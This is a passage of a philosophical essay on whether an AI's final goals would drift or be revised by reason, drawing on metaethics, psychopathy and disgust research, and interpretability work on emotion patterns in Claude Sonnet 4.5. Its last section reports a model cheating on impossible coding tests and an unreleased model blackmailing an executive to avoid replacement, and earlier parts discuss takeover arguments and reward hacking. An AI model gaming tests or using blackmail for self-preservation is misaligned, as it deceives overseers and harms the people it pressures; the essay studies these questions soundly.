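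If the premise does hold, the guardian's reason to keep its goal stable makes the result harder to undo. Suppose it settles on metabolism because that was the first entry in a list. It then has an instrumental reason to protect that goal, and will resist engineers who try to explain that they meant sentience. A hundred guardians with differently ordered lists could settle on several different goals, and each would defend its own just as firmly. Armstrong similarly asks why people who expect AIs to lose their original goals assume that they would all converge on the same new ones, when accidents could just as well lead them to different ones.

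The guardian would also have no reason to prepare for the discovery. All futures without vital force are equally good by its original goal, so it would gain nothing by deciding beforehand what to protect in them. If engineers care which creatures it protects after the discovery, they would have to give it a standard beforehand.

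## If rationalism is right, does a goal without feeling drift?

A rationalist might say that engineers don't have to give the guardian a standard, because any agent that can reason already has one. On this view, if reason supports the guardian's goal, an agent without feelings should keep it more reliably than a person would, because no change of mood can weaken it. But if nothing supports the goal, as presumably nothing supports counting the sand on Boracay, the agent should give it up once it notices this.

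Giving up the goal for this reason would be a justified revision, not drift, because a standard the agent accepts would require the change. The result should also be predictable, whereas guardians that pick a successor goal from a list could end up with almost any goal, depending on the order of the list. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2015) describes a different view, on which new knowledge should change what you want and rational beings will eventually want the same things. If that view is right, a hundred machines that start with different pointless goals should all move towards the same better ones. Convergence wouldn't prove that reason was responsible, since machines that learned from the same data might converge on the same mistake.

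The sand-counter may never have accepted that goals need support. If it comes to accept this and gives up counting sand in a single step, the change is drift on the strict definition. Rationalists can avoid this result if they hold, as Korsgaard does, that anyone who acts is already committed to standards of reason.

### Are agents without feelings steadier?

Kant describes a philanthropist who keeps helping people after grief has numbed his sympathy, which makes it plausible that reason can keep a goal steady when feeling fails. A guardian that never got bored or resentful would avoid some common causes of neglect. But an agent that relies only on reason is more exposed to bad reasoning. Without his feelings, Huckleberry Finn would presumably have turned Jim in, as people had taught him to.

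An unfeeling agent could also deceive itself. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, contrasts wishful thinking, in which people believe what they want to be true, with "thinkful wishing", in which they adjust what they want to suit what they believe. Someone who can't reach a bunch of grapes, for example, may decide that they never wanted it. An AI that learns its goals could have a similar incentive, because it would expect to score better if its real goal turned out to be an easy one. Petersen cites Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who showed that a standard version of one such design has this incentive. The AI doesn't need to feel anything for this to happen, so a lack of feeling protects a goal from moods but not from every kind of bias.

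### Totschnig's argument from validity

Totschnig's argument about vital force and the metre concerned what a goal means. He has another argument, which he calls incontrovertible, about whether an agent would consider its goal valid:

1. An AI as capable as a human would have a general understanding of the world, including its own construction and history.
2. It would therefore understand what goals are.
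3. A goal is not a brute fact. It has a claim on an agent only if it serves some value or principle.
4. So the AI would pursue the goal we gave it only if that goal seemed valid in light of the values it recognised.

The sand-counter would ask what counting sand was good for. If the only reason it found was that an engineer had instructed it to, it would stop.

Totschnig doesn't say which values the AI would recognise, because philosophers disagree about where values come from. He distinguishes four main accounts, which trace values to the world (objectivism), the faculty of reason (Kantianism), the process that produced the agent (the evolutionary account) or the agent's own will (subjectivism). He thinks that on all four, we should expect the AI to change its original goal once it finds values in the relevant source.

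This seems too strong for two of the accounts. On the subjectivist account, an AI that consults its own will may find that it wants to count sand. On the evolutionary account, the process that produced the AI may have rewarded it for counting sand, in which case its history would support that goal. The argument works better on the objectivist and Kantian accounts, but these are already forms of rationalism or close to it. The argument therefore gives some reason to think that a goal would change if rationalism is true, but much less reason to think that any general intelligence would change its goal.

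A Humean will also object to the third step. Even if only a value can give a goal a legitimate claim on an agent, a goal without such a claim might still motivate the agent. And if every goal needs a value to support it, we can ask what supports the value. If values need no support, Totschnig has to explain why final goals do.

Defenders of stable goals, such as Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, say that people change their ultimate aims because evolution left them with conflicting impulses, which a well-built machine wouldn't have. Totschnig replies that people sometimes change direction because they have reached a different view of where value comes from. This happens in religious conversions, for instance, but it doesn't follow that a machine would look for such a view. The Ethics Blog (2022) complains that Totschnig is still projecting human self-images onto AI. The complaint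 has some force here, because wanting a justification for your life may be a human concern rather than part of intelligence.

Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, replies to Totschnig as a computer scientist. She agrees that we are likely to build AIs that change their utility functions, but for more ordinary reasons. No agent has a perfect model of the world, so an agent's action might change its utility function unexpectedly. An agent that is short of time might also settle for an action that is good enough, and so fail to reject some actions that alter its goal. But an accidental change to a goal is drift, and a change that results from settling for good enough may well be too. Dennis gives good reasons to doubt that goals will stay fixed, but they aren't reasons to expect goals to improve.

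Totschnig sees his conclusion as good news because we needn't fear that an AI will turn the universe into paperclips, and as bad news because we can't hope to control a general AI by choosing its goal. The values it finds might not favour us. Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI could come to see people as a threat and deliberately try to eliminate them.

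### Hume's dilemma

Suppose the sand-counter decides to protect the beach instead. If it has a reason, counting sand must have failed to meet some standard, and meeting that standard was apparently its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change was arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma" in *Superintelligence as superethical*, and it seems to show that no agent can learn a final goal.

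The dilemma is also a problem for Totschnig's argument, since the values his AI uses to judge its goal look like a further goal. Dennis imagines such a program, in which a high-level function that represents serving humanity can replace a lower-level one that represents making paperclips once there are enough paperclips. The program could look very flexible, but its high-level function would never change.

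Petersen's answer begins with Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who gives up hoarding money and starts spreading good cheer. Even if Scrooge always wanted to be happy, "happiness" is so vague that deciding what it consists of isn't much like finding a means to it. On a view called specificationism, some practical reasoning makes an overly abstract end more concrete. Scrooge can learn a final goal in this sense even though he had a vague version of it from the start.

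Preferring one specification to another would still require a standard. Petersen proposes overall coherence among an agent's beliefs and aims, which he thinks is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. For example, a goal that both requires and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres long is incoherent, and so is aiming to make paperclips from a material you believe doesn't exist. Coherence reasoning resembles seating guests at a wedding. You could score how well each pair would get on and look for the arrangement with the highest total, without treating anyone's seat as fixed.

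In his 2020 paper, Petersen allows that we could call maximal coherence the true and unchanging final goal of such an agent. This accepts one side of the dilemma but concedes little, because the goal constrains the agent so little that almost everything else about it can change. He adds that no agent could seek coherence purely for its own sake, because it must already have other aims to make coherent, such as a desire for food. A Humean could agree with most of this, since reason here organises an agent's aims but doesn't create them from nothing.

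Petersen's own example shows how much depends on the aims an agent starts with. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. Petersen imagines that he scored each university on three objectives:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

If the objectives count equally, Columbia wins by 20 to 19. Harvard wins by 67 to 61 if Raiffa gives them weights of 5, 3 and 2, and Columbia wins by 69 to 61 if he gives them weights of 3, 3 and 4. Each choice is coherent given its weights. Petersen thinks that some combinations really are better than others, because people agonise over such decisions and wouldn't if the answer were arbitrary. But the agonising shows only that people believe there is a better answer, and a Humean will say that the right weights depend on how much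 Raiffa cares about each objective.

### The coherent Caligula

Petersen mentions Gibbard's objection to Korsgaard that a thoroughly coherent Caligula, who aims to maximise the suffering in the world, seems possible. The real Caligula, a Roman emperor notorious for cruelty, presumably wanted to avoid suffering himself. A coherent one could accept that more suffering is better even when it is his own, and then none of his aims would conflict. If reason requires only coherence, it won't reform this Caligula, and it may make him more dangerous by removing the inconsistencies that would have got in his way.

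Petersen tries to derive ethics from coherence, using personal identity. He starts with the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except for pain on any future Tuesday. Sharon Street describes a woman like this, Hortense, who books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her to the surgery. Petersen thinks she is plainly incoherent, because a coherent agent has to be able to cooperate with its future selves.

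Petersen then argues that because software can copy and divide itself, an AI would see no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants. It would want its descendants to share its goals, and should recognise that its designers wanted the same of it. It would therefore consult their purposes to work out its own goal. The designers inherited purposes from others too, so he thinks the AI would end up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, which is close to ethical reasoning.

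The weak step is the one from descendants back to designers. An AI wants its descendants to share its goals because that helps achieve those goals, but this gives it no similar reason to adopt its designers' goals. In the same way, a father who wants his son to run the family shop may have refused to run his own father's. Street also points out that someone could be indifferent to future Tuesdays without inner conflict if on Tuesdays she still felt pain but didn't mind it, so a strange goal is not necessarily incoherent. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at only about 30%.

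### Could an AI take over without questioning its goal?

A standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity has two premises. One is that superintelligent AI, which would far surpass people in almost every domain, is a realistic prospect and would be out of our control. The other is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the premises are both true only if they use "intelligence" in different senses. On their view, an AI would need general intelligence like ours to escape our control, but the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given goal.

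Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a program that plays Go. Today's programs have no information about anything beyond the board. A dangerous one would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. They ask why a program that could think of this couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to do the same.

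They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out his orders, and general intelligence to the general of the army, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is. She may decide to lose a battle to win the war. But this example seems to support the other side, because the general rethinks everything except whether to win the war. She could be brilliant at her job without ever asking whether her country should be fighting.

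Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether some things matter more than Go and might conclude that they don't. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false claims. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim that sparing humanity is better is false when sparing humanity doesn't affect the number of wins. Müller and Cannon might instead mean something that doesn't depend on the program's goal, such as causing less suffering. The program could then agree that killing everyone causes more suffering and still not care about that.

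Häggström also imagines a paperclip maker that wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each led to, so it would usually keep its own. It might switch if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, and promised to maintain a mountain of them in return. But it would then be switching for the sake of paperclips, so this isn't an example of reason overruling a goal.

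The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a machine couldn't simply see that preserving ecosystems was the better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its mind for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible, which a rationalist disputes.

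Häggström thinks the rationalist is right only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, though he doesn't claim to have refuted it.

Following a suggestion by Armstrong, Häggström pictures an AI's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the path could end almost anywhere, whereas if the Tall Order is true, it can end in only one place. There might also be an intermediate number of endpoints, in which case the goal that engineers first give the AI determines which one it reaches. Coherence would probably produce something like this, and Caligula's goal would be one of the endpoints.

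### Knowing what is right without caring

Müller and Cannon allow that an AI might see that its goal was wrong but lack the motivation to change it. They think that anyone who relies on this possibility has to argue for it. Dung argues for it in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* He grants that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at answering moral questions and writing ethics papers, and that it could reconsider its goal. But he says that if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it usually has no motive to replace that goal.

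This reasoning assumes that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it serves a goal the AI already has. Kantians and many motivational internalists reject that. Dung therefore considers what follows if there are objective moral truths (moral realism), a superintelligence knows them, and its moral judgments always motivate it (internalism). In a 2020 survey, 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. The survey doesn't show how many hold both views, and Dung suspects that realists are especially likely to reject internalism.

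He argues that internalism would not make the superintelligence moral even if it were true. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice but feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists accept that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor's statement "I ought to keep my promise" expresses a genuine moral judgment. The professor may mean only that other people would say so. Similarly, if a machine announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies that the machine didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong. It doesn't rule out building such a machine.

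Dung seems right about internalism, taken as a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. A rationalist can make the stronger claim that the professor lacks some insight and isn't just misusing a word. McDowell would say this of the spouse who needs willpower to stay faithful. A machine without this kind of insight would fail to understand something, however well it wrote about ethics. But it would need a motive to acquire the insight, and the goal of making paperclips might not give it one.

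Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, connects intelligence and morality less abstractly. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other, so that engineers couldn't easily remove one without damaging the other. Dung replies that Railton's suggestion concerns abilities. To undermine the orthogonality thesis, someone would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to acquire certain abilities.

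Dung thinks reinforcement learning, in which engineers train a system by rewarding some results more than others, gives some evidence against this. Engineers can train systems to pursue almost any reward very well, even a meaningless one. Some programs have learned to collect points in a video game by circling indefinitely instead of playing as the designers intended. But these programs had narrow abilities, and Dung says it is still an open question whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks no matter what reward it was trained on.

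### What would the guardian do?

If Totschnig is right, the guardian might abandon its goal before it learned any biology. It could ask why things with vital force deserved protection and find no good answer, even if vital force existed. So rationalism predicts change in some cases where the argument for drift does not, because that argument applies only when the agent's world model fails.

Once the guardian learns that there is no vital force, coherence requires it to stop trying to protect things that have it, just as Petersen's machine has to stop planning to use a material that doesn't exist. Whether coherence also requires a particular successor goal depends on what else the guardian wants. If it wants to prevent distress, protecting sentient beings fits best. If it wants to keep the soil fertile, it has a reason to protect anything with a metabolism, since fertile soil depends on microbes.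 If it has no other aims, it could be coherent with any of the successor goals, or with no goal at all.

An objective truth about what deserves protection could settle the guardian's choice, provided the guardian could learn it. But if only someone who has felt pain can know how bad it is, a guardian without feeling might never learn that dogs have a stronger claim than yeast, however well it reasoned. A rationalist who expects the guardian to choose sentience has to hold that an agent can know how bad pain is without having felt any.

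### What would a real system need?

Suppose one part of a program reasons about ethics and writes reports, while another part picks whichever action will count the most sand. Even if the reports were flawless, the program would keep counting sand unless something connected the two parts.

Engineers have built some connections of this kind. Dennis describes an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, which can veto a choice of target that breaks the laws of war. A later design can also make a system consider options it had overlooked. Neither replaces the system's goal. Dennis can imagine a similar mechanism that would replace it, but she says there is no widely agreed way for a system to acquire new final goals. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) proposes a design that checks each change to an agent's goals against a set of norms before the change takes effect.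 Because people specify the norms, the design would keep goals within limits already chosen and wouldn't lead the agent to question those limits.

In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) argue that engineers should build machines that judge for themselves which ends are good. They claim that a machine that pursues pointless ends efficiently isn't really intelligent. This is mostly a proposal about how to use the word, and withholding it from a machine that counts sand wouldn't make the machine any less effective at counting. But they think engineers should design responsiveness to reasons into machines, which is more plausible than expecting it to appear by itself.

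To predict that a particular system will change its goal, a rationalist has to show that reason condemns the goal and doesn't merely permit others, that the system can discover this, and that the discovery would affect its choices strongly enough to outweigh whatever keeps it pursuing the old goal. If engineers build in this connection between discovery and choice, a Humean will call it a desire to do what is right, while a Kantian will say that every rational agent already has it. Both would make the same prediction about that program, but only the Kantian has grounds to expect the connection in a program whose engineers never thought of it.

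## What do studies of people and language models show?

In people, feeling might be what connects moral judgments to choices. Psychologists have looked for evidence in people who lack some of the usual feelings, such as psychopaths, who feel little for others, and patients whose emotional responses changed after brain damage. All of these people still have some feelings, so their position is not quite the guardian's. They also tend to have other problems, such as impulsiveness, so it is hard to tell how much of their behavior the missing feelings explain.

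### Can psychopaths tell a moral wrong from a broken rule?

According to *Psychopaths and blame*, children as young as three agree that talking in class is acceptable if the teacher allows it, but say that hitting would still be wrong. Psychologists call the wrongness of hitting "authority-independent", because permission from an authority doesn't change it. They use the distinction to test whether someone sees morality as more than a list of rules.

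In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave this test to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in secure psychiatric hospitals in Britain. The psychopaths came under a legal category called "Psychopathic Disorder", according to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*. If moral judgment depends on feeling for victims, psychopaths should treat hitting someone much like talking in class, as something a person in authority could permit. They did treat the two alike, but they tended to say that neither would be acceptable, even if someone in authority permitted it. They were also less likely than the other patients to say that an act was wrong because it harmed the victim.

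Many sentimentalists take this to show that psychopaths know the rules but can't tell which ones matter morally, because they don't empathise with the people who get hurt. That explains why the patients failed to separate the two kinds of act, but not why they condemned everything. Blair suggested that they judged every offence as harshly as they could to show that they had reformed.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) designed a version of the test that removed this temptation. They told 109 prisoners in advance how many of the listed acts other people considered wrong even without a rule against them, so nobody could make a good impression by condemning the whole list. A prisoner's total psychopathy score didn't predict how well he sorted the acts, but IQ and some components of psychopathy helped to predict it. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough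 evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong. Their study should count for more than Blair's because its sample was five times as large and its design was better.

Feeling may still matter for some moral judgments. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports that people in the general community with strong psychopathic traits judged differently from others about causing emotional distress. Its explanation is that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can learn as words, whereas responding to others' distress is usually how people learn that it is bad to frighten them. This explains how humans acquire the judgment, but a machine might learn the same thing from a description.

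In *Norms with feeling*, the sentimentalist philosopher Shaun Nichols (2002) argued that recognising moral wrongs requires both information about which actions are forbidden and an emotional mechanism that makes some of these prohibitions seem more than conventional. If so, people should judge a breach of manners more like a moral offence when it is also disgusting. He found that people distinguish spitting at the table from ordinary breaches of convention in the same ways that they distinguish moral offences. In *Sentimentalism naturalized*, he adds that rules also make a separate contribution. On this view, a person who felt nothing could still know what was forbidden, but might not see why a host's permission would excuse using the wrong fork but not spitting.

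### Does a passing disgust change a moral judgment?

If emotions cause moral judgments, people should judge more harshly when they feel disgusted for an unrelated reason, which psychologists call "incidental" disgust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes several experiments that seemed to confirm this. People condemned bad behaviour more severely at a sticky table covered in pizza boxes than at a clean one. They were also harsher after a bitter drink. People hypnotised to feel queasy at an innocuous word judged characters in a story more harshly when the word appeared in it.

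Landy and Goodwin (2015) explain in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* why disgust makes a good test. People usually get angry because they already think someone has done wrong, so an apparent effect of anger might be an effect of that thought. Disgust avoids this problem because a bad smell can cause it before people have judged anyone.

Landy and Goodwin combined the results of 50 studies, published and unpublished. On average, disgust made moral judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations. If ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 20, this would be about two points. Journals are more likely to publish positive results, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the effect disappeared (−0.01). They consider even the uncorrected figure an upper bound, because many of the experiments had confounds.

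Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, disagree. They combined 101 studies and found an overall effect of 0.40 standard deviations, or 0.30 in the 61 studies of passing disgust. They found little sign of publication bias, but they included only peer-reviewed publications, and they counted political and religious attitudes alongside moral judgments. Their studies' results also varied far more than chance would explain. Tastes, smells and other sensations had an average effect of 0.41, while dirty surroundings had an effect of only 0.05. Landy and Goodwin also found the largest effects for taste and smell, so a foul drink may affect moral judgment even if a messy desk doesn't. For passing disgust in general, Landy and Goodwin's estimate seems safer because they looked for unpublished studies.

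The philosopher Joshua May used evidence of this kind in 2018 to defend rationalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that incidental emotions have at most small effects on moral judgment, so they can't be its main source. People's judgments do respond to whether an agent acted intentionally and whether the agent used physical force on the victim. May thinks people apply general principles to such features to infer whether an act is right or wrong, often quickly and without noticing. Following Heidi Maibom, he also argues that faulty reasoning explains psychopaths' moral judgments better than a lack of emotion does.

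Kauppinen replies in the same encyclopedia that incidental emotion is the wrong test of sentimentalism. Sentimentalists think people condemn theft because *theft* makes them angry, which doesn't commit them to thinking that a smell in the room determines what people believe about theft. They can also allow that people reason about what happened and who intended it before responding with emotion. Kauppinen adds that sentimentalists can explain why apes get angry about much the same things that people call wrong, while rationalists have to treat this as a coincidence.

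He seems right about the test, and some of Salvo and colleagues' own figures support him. In 12 studies where both the disgust and the moral judgment were directed at other people, the effect was 0.68, but in eight where the disgust had no particular target, it was −0.03. The difference weakened when they excluded the most extreme results. The point about apes is less convincing. Apes and people can both be injured and robbed, so anger might have evolved to resist the same acts that reason condemns.

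Judgments about crimes against strangers pose another difficulty for sentimentalists. According to *Do Emotions Play an Essential Role in Moral Judgments?*, a review of research on disgust, anger, sympathy and guilt, people reliably feel emotions only when the conduct they are judging affects them or someone they value. Yet they readily condemn crimes against people they will never meet. A follower of Hume could reply that people judge these crimes by what they would feel if they were closer to them. But then the emotion needn't occur during the judgment, so experiments that change what people feel while judging can't show much about whether moral judgment depends on emotion.

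A lasting disposition to feel disgust is a better example of a sentiment than a moment of queasiness. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between how easily people are disgusted and how severely they judge. The link seems real but modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation. The correlation doesn't show which causes which. Landy and Goodwin point out that severe people may notice more disgusting things, because someone who strongly disapproves of owners who don't clean up after their dogs will look out for dog mess.

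### Can people judge well and not be moved?

Feeling might matter more for acting on a moral judgment than for making one. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) asked people what was acceptable in imaginary situations and what they would do. People with strong psychopathic traits differed from others only in what they said they would do. We would expect this if feeling mainly supplies motivation, though people may not act as they say they would.

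In a 2003 article, the philosopher and neuroscientist Adina Roskies discussed patients who seemed to be a clearer case. They have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that links decisions with emotion. Their intelligence is often normal, and they give ordinary answers to many moral questions. But their conduct deteriorates after the injury, and they lack the slight sweating response that most people have to emotionally charged pictures. Roskies concluded that these patients sincerely judge that they ought to do things without being motivated to do them, which would make motivational internalism false.

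An internalist can question each part of this evidence. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine objected that the patients mostly answered questions about hypothetical situations. Someone can know what a person should do in a story without thinking "I ought to do this now", which is the kind of judgment internalists expect to motivate. Sweating is also a doubtful measure of motivation, since Hume's calm passions could move people without making them sweat. Some of the patients' judgments are also abnormal. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that six people with this kind of damage were unusually willing to approve of directly harming one person to save several others. Roskies's patients show at least that people can keep a good deal of moral knowledge while their behaviour deteriorates badly, but they don't prove that a sincere judgment can leave someone entirely unmoved.

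One patient, known as EVR, is relevant to the idea that sentiment chooses between options when reasoning can't. He was a successful accountant until surgeons removed a brain tumour when he was 35. Afterwards he still had a high IQ and could discuss moral problems well, but he lost several jobs, went bankrupt and divorced twice. He could spend hours deciding where to eat, comparing each restaurant's menu, seating plan and management, and still not settle on one. The neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied him, thought that emotional signals normally mark some options as better or worse before a person has finished weighing them up. That explanation fits EVR, but the tumour and surgery may also have damaged his ability to plan. Even if he needed feeling to choose a restaurant, a program can break a tie without it, for example by picking the first name in the list.

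In a 2002 article, Kennett argued that autistic people provide evidence for Kant. Some of them, she said, find it hard to understand how others feel but care a great deal about doing the right thing, and work out what that is by reasoning. They resemble Kant's honest man who is cold by temperament but helps from duty. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, describes a reply by Elisa Aaltola, who distinguishes cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what another person feels, from affective empathy, which involves feeling something similar oneself. According to the research she relies on, autistic people tend to have less cognitive empathy but plenty of affective empathy, while psychopaths tend to show the opposite pattern. She concludes that morality requires affective empathy.

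If Aaltola is right about the psychology, autistic people don't show that anyone can be moral without feeling for others. They may have trouble reading a friend's face but be very upset to learn that the friend is miserable. The philosopher Victoria McGeer suggests that some autistic people's commitment to rules comes from a strong emotional need for order, so it would still depend on feeling, though of a different kind. Kennett could still say that this commitment doesn't depend on empathy. That would count against theories that base all morality on empathy, but not against the broader sentimentalist claim that moral motivation needs some feeling.

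Semler rejects Aaltola's conclusion about psychopaths. Psychopaths might fully understand morality but choose to ignore it, in which case they are moral agents, but bad ones. Or they might fall short of moral agency because they are poor at governing themselves by reasons, rather than because they lack affective empathy. Neither possibility is far-fetched, and while both remain open, we can't tell from the case of psychopaths which of their deficits matters for moral agency.

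### Do feelings keep a norm alive?

These studies concern what people judge or do at a particular time. The closest test of whether feeling preserves a norm over a long period uses *On Good Manners for Boys*, which the Dutch scholar Erasmus published in 1530. Some of its rules, such as not wiping your nose on your clothes, are still familiar. Others have disappeared, including the advice to lay your napkin over your left shoulder or arm.

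Nichols predicted that rules against disgusting acts would last longer than other rules. People remember emotionally charged information better, so they should be more likely to enforce such rules and teach them to their children. *When does psychology drive culture?* (Morin, 2011) describes how Nichols took rules from several representative parts of the book and had two groups of people classify them. One group used a checklist to decide whether breaking each rule would provoke "core disgust", the kind people feel about things like bodily waste. The other group said whether each rule was still part of the manners they knew. *On the Genealogy of Norms* (Nichols, 2002) reports that rules against disgusting acts were much more likely to have survived, with most of them still in use and most of the others gone.

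The people who rated the rules had grown up with modern manners, and some behaviour may disgust us partly *because* the rule against it survived. Using separate groups doesn't remove this problem, though the checklist should reduce it. The sociologist Norbert Elias believed that Europeans had gradually become easier to disgust, but Nichols thinks that their disgust stayed much the same while their manners changed to fit it. People may also have kept rules about mucus and spit because breaking them spread disease. Disgust would still have a role if, as many psychologists believe, it evolved to protect people from infection.

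Even if Nichols is right, this kind of stability takes a long time to appear. Morin points out that Erasmus was one of the most famous intellectuals in Europe and that his book went through 130 editions. A few years after publication, his authority might have mattered more to a rule's survival than anyone's disgust. Morin thinks that common human reactions influence a tradition most when it passes through many people, each of whom teaches only a few others. At each step somebody may forget a rule or leave it out, and rules that provoke a strong reaction are more likely to be passed on.

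A tradition can also last without much natural appeal if institutions support it. Morin compares two religions on the island of Malaita, in the Solomon Islands. The Kwaio people of the mountains believed for about two thousand years in ancestral spirits who cause illness and crop failures. They passed this belief on in tiny, scattered settlements, where a less gripping idea would probably have died out. Christian missionaries on the coast teach that God is both three and one, which is much harder to grasp and remember. But they have books, schools and standard lessons, so the doctrine doesn't depend on memory alone.

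A machine's goal is more like the missionaries' doctrine. Engineers can store the instruction to protect things with vital force in a file, so the guardian will not forget it. Disgust might help a norm survive among guardians that taught each other in conversation, but exact copying would preserve it better. Neither disgust nor copying would settle what the instruction meant once the guardians learned that there was no vital force. Nichols's study compares rules whose meaning stayed fairly clear, since people in 1530 and today can agree about what counts as wiping your nose on your sleeve.

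There is less evidence about whether feeling keeps an individual's goals steady. The standard checklist for diagnosing psychopathy includes both shallow emotion and a lack of realistic long-term goals, so people who get the diagnosis often have both. EVR also found it hard to stick to a plan. These facts fit both accounts, since a sentimentalist can say that these people change course because nothing matters to them for long, while a rationalist such as Kennett can say that they can't treat their own past decisions as reasons. The argument for drift applies when a discovery deprives someone's goals of meaning, and none of this research followed people through such a discovery.

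### Emotion concepts in a language model

An AI that learned from human writing may have something like emotions even if nobody meant it to. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for them in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. A language model first learns to predict the next words in a huge collection of mostly human-written text. An angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so the model predicts better if it can represent anger. Further training then teaches the model to answer as a particular character, here a helpful assistant called Claude. The model may draw on what it has learned about human emotions to play that part.

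The researchers listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged the activity for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. This left a pattern of activity characteristic of each emotion. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

To check that these patterns tracked meaning and not just emotional words, the researchers gave the model messages that were identical except for a number. In one set, a user mentioned taking some Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker.

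Next they tested whether the patterns were related to what the model prefers. They listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose between every two of them, in both orders, which makes 64 × 63 = 4,032 questions. They used the answers to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used to rank chess players by their results against each other. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

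Activities that activated the "blissful" pattern more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" pattern more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74). These correlations could have been a side effect of something else about the activities, so the researchers also used steering, which means artificially adding a pattern to the model's internal activity. They did this while the model read about half of the activities, and left the other half alone.

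| Pattern | Correlation with preference | Average change in Elo score after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Blissful | 0.71 | +212 |
| Hostile | −0.74 | −303 |

On the usual chess rating scale, an activity that wins half of its contests against a rival would win about 77% of them after gaining 212 points, or about 15% after losing 303. The researchers steered with 35 patterns, and those that correlated more strongly with preference also tended to change it more when added (a correlation of 0.85).

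This is good evidence that the patterns affect the model's stated preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues call them part of the model's "functional emotions" and stress that these don't imply any felt experience. It is less clear whether the patterns work as desires or as beliefs. Adding "blissful" to the model's representation of an activity may have strengthened the model's desire for the activity, or it may have made the model represent the activity as more pleasant, which would be closer to changing a belief. Humeans and their opponents could therefore both accept the result.

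### Do these states make a model's goals more stable?

Functional emotions can also work against what a model's developers want. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the research, describes coding tasks with requirements that were impossible to meet honestly. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger with each failure and peaked when the model considered a trick that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Steering with "desperate" increased such cheating, and steering with "calm" reduced it. The model's reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical even as it cheated, so a person who read only the text might not have noticed anything wrong.

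In another test, the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had found out that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic never released, blackmailed the executive in 22% of such scenarios. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. The effects of other patterns were harder to predict. Moderately strengthening "anger" increased blackmail, but strengthening it a lot led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Weakening the "nervous" pattern also increased blackmail.

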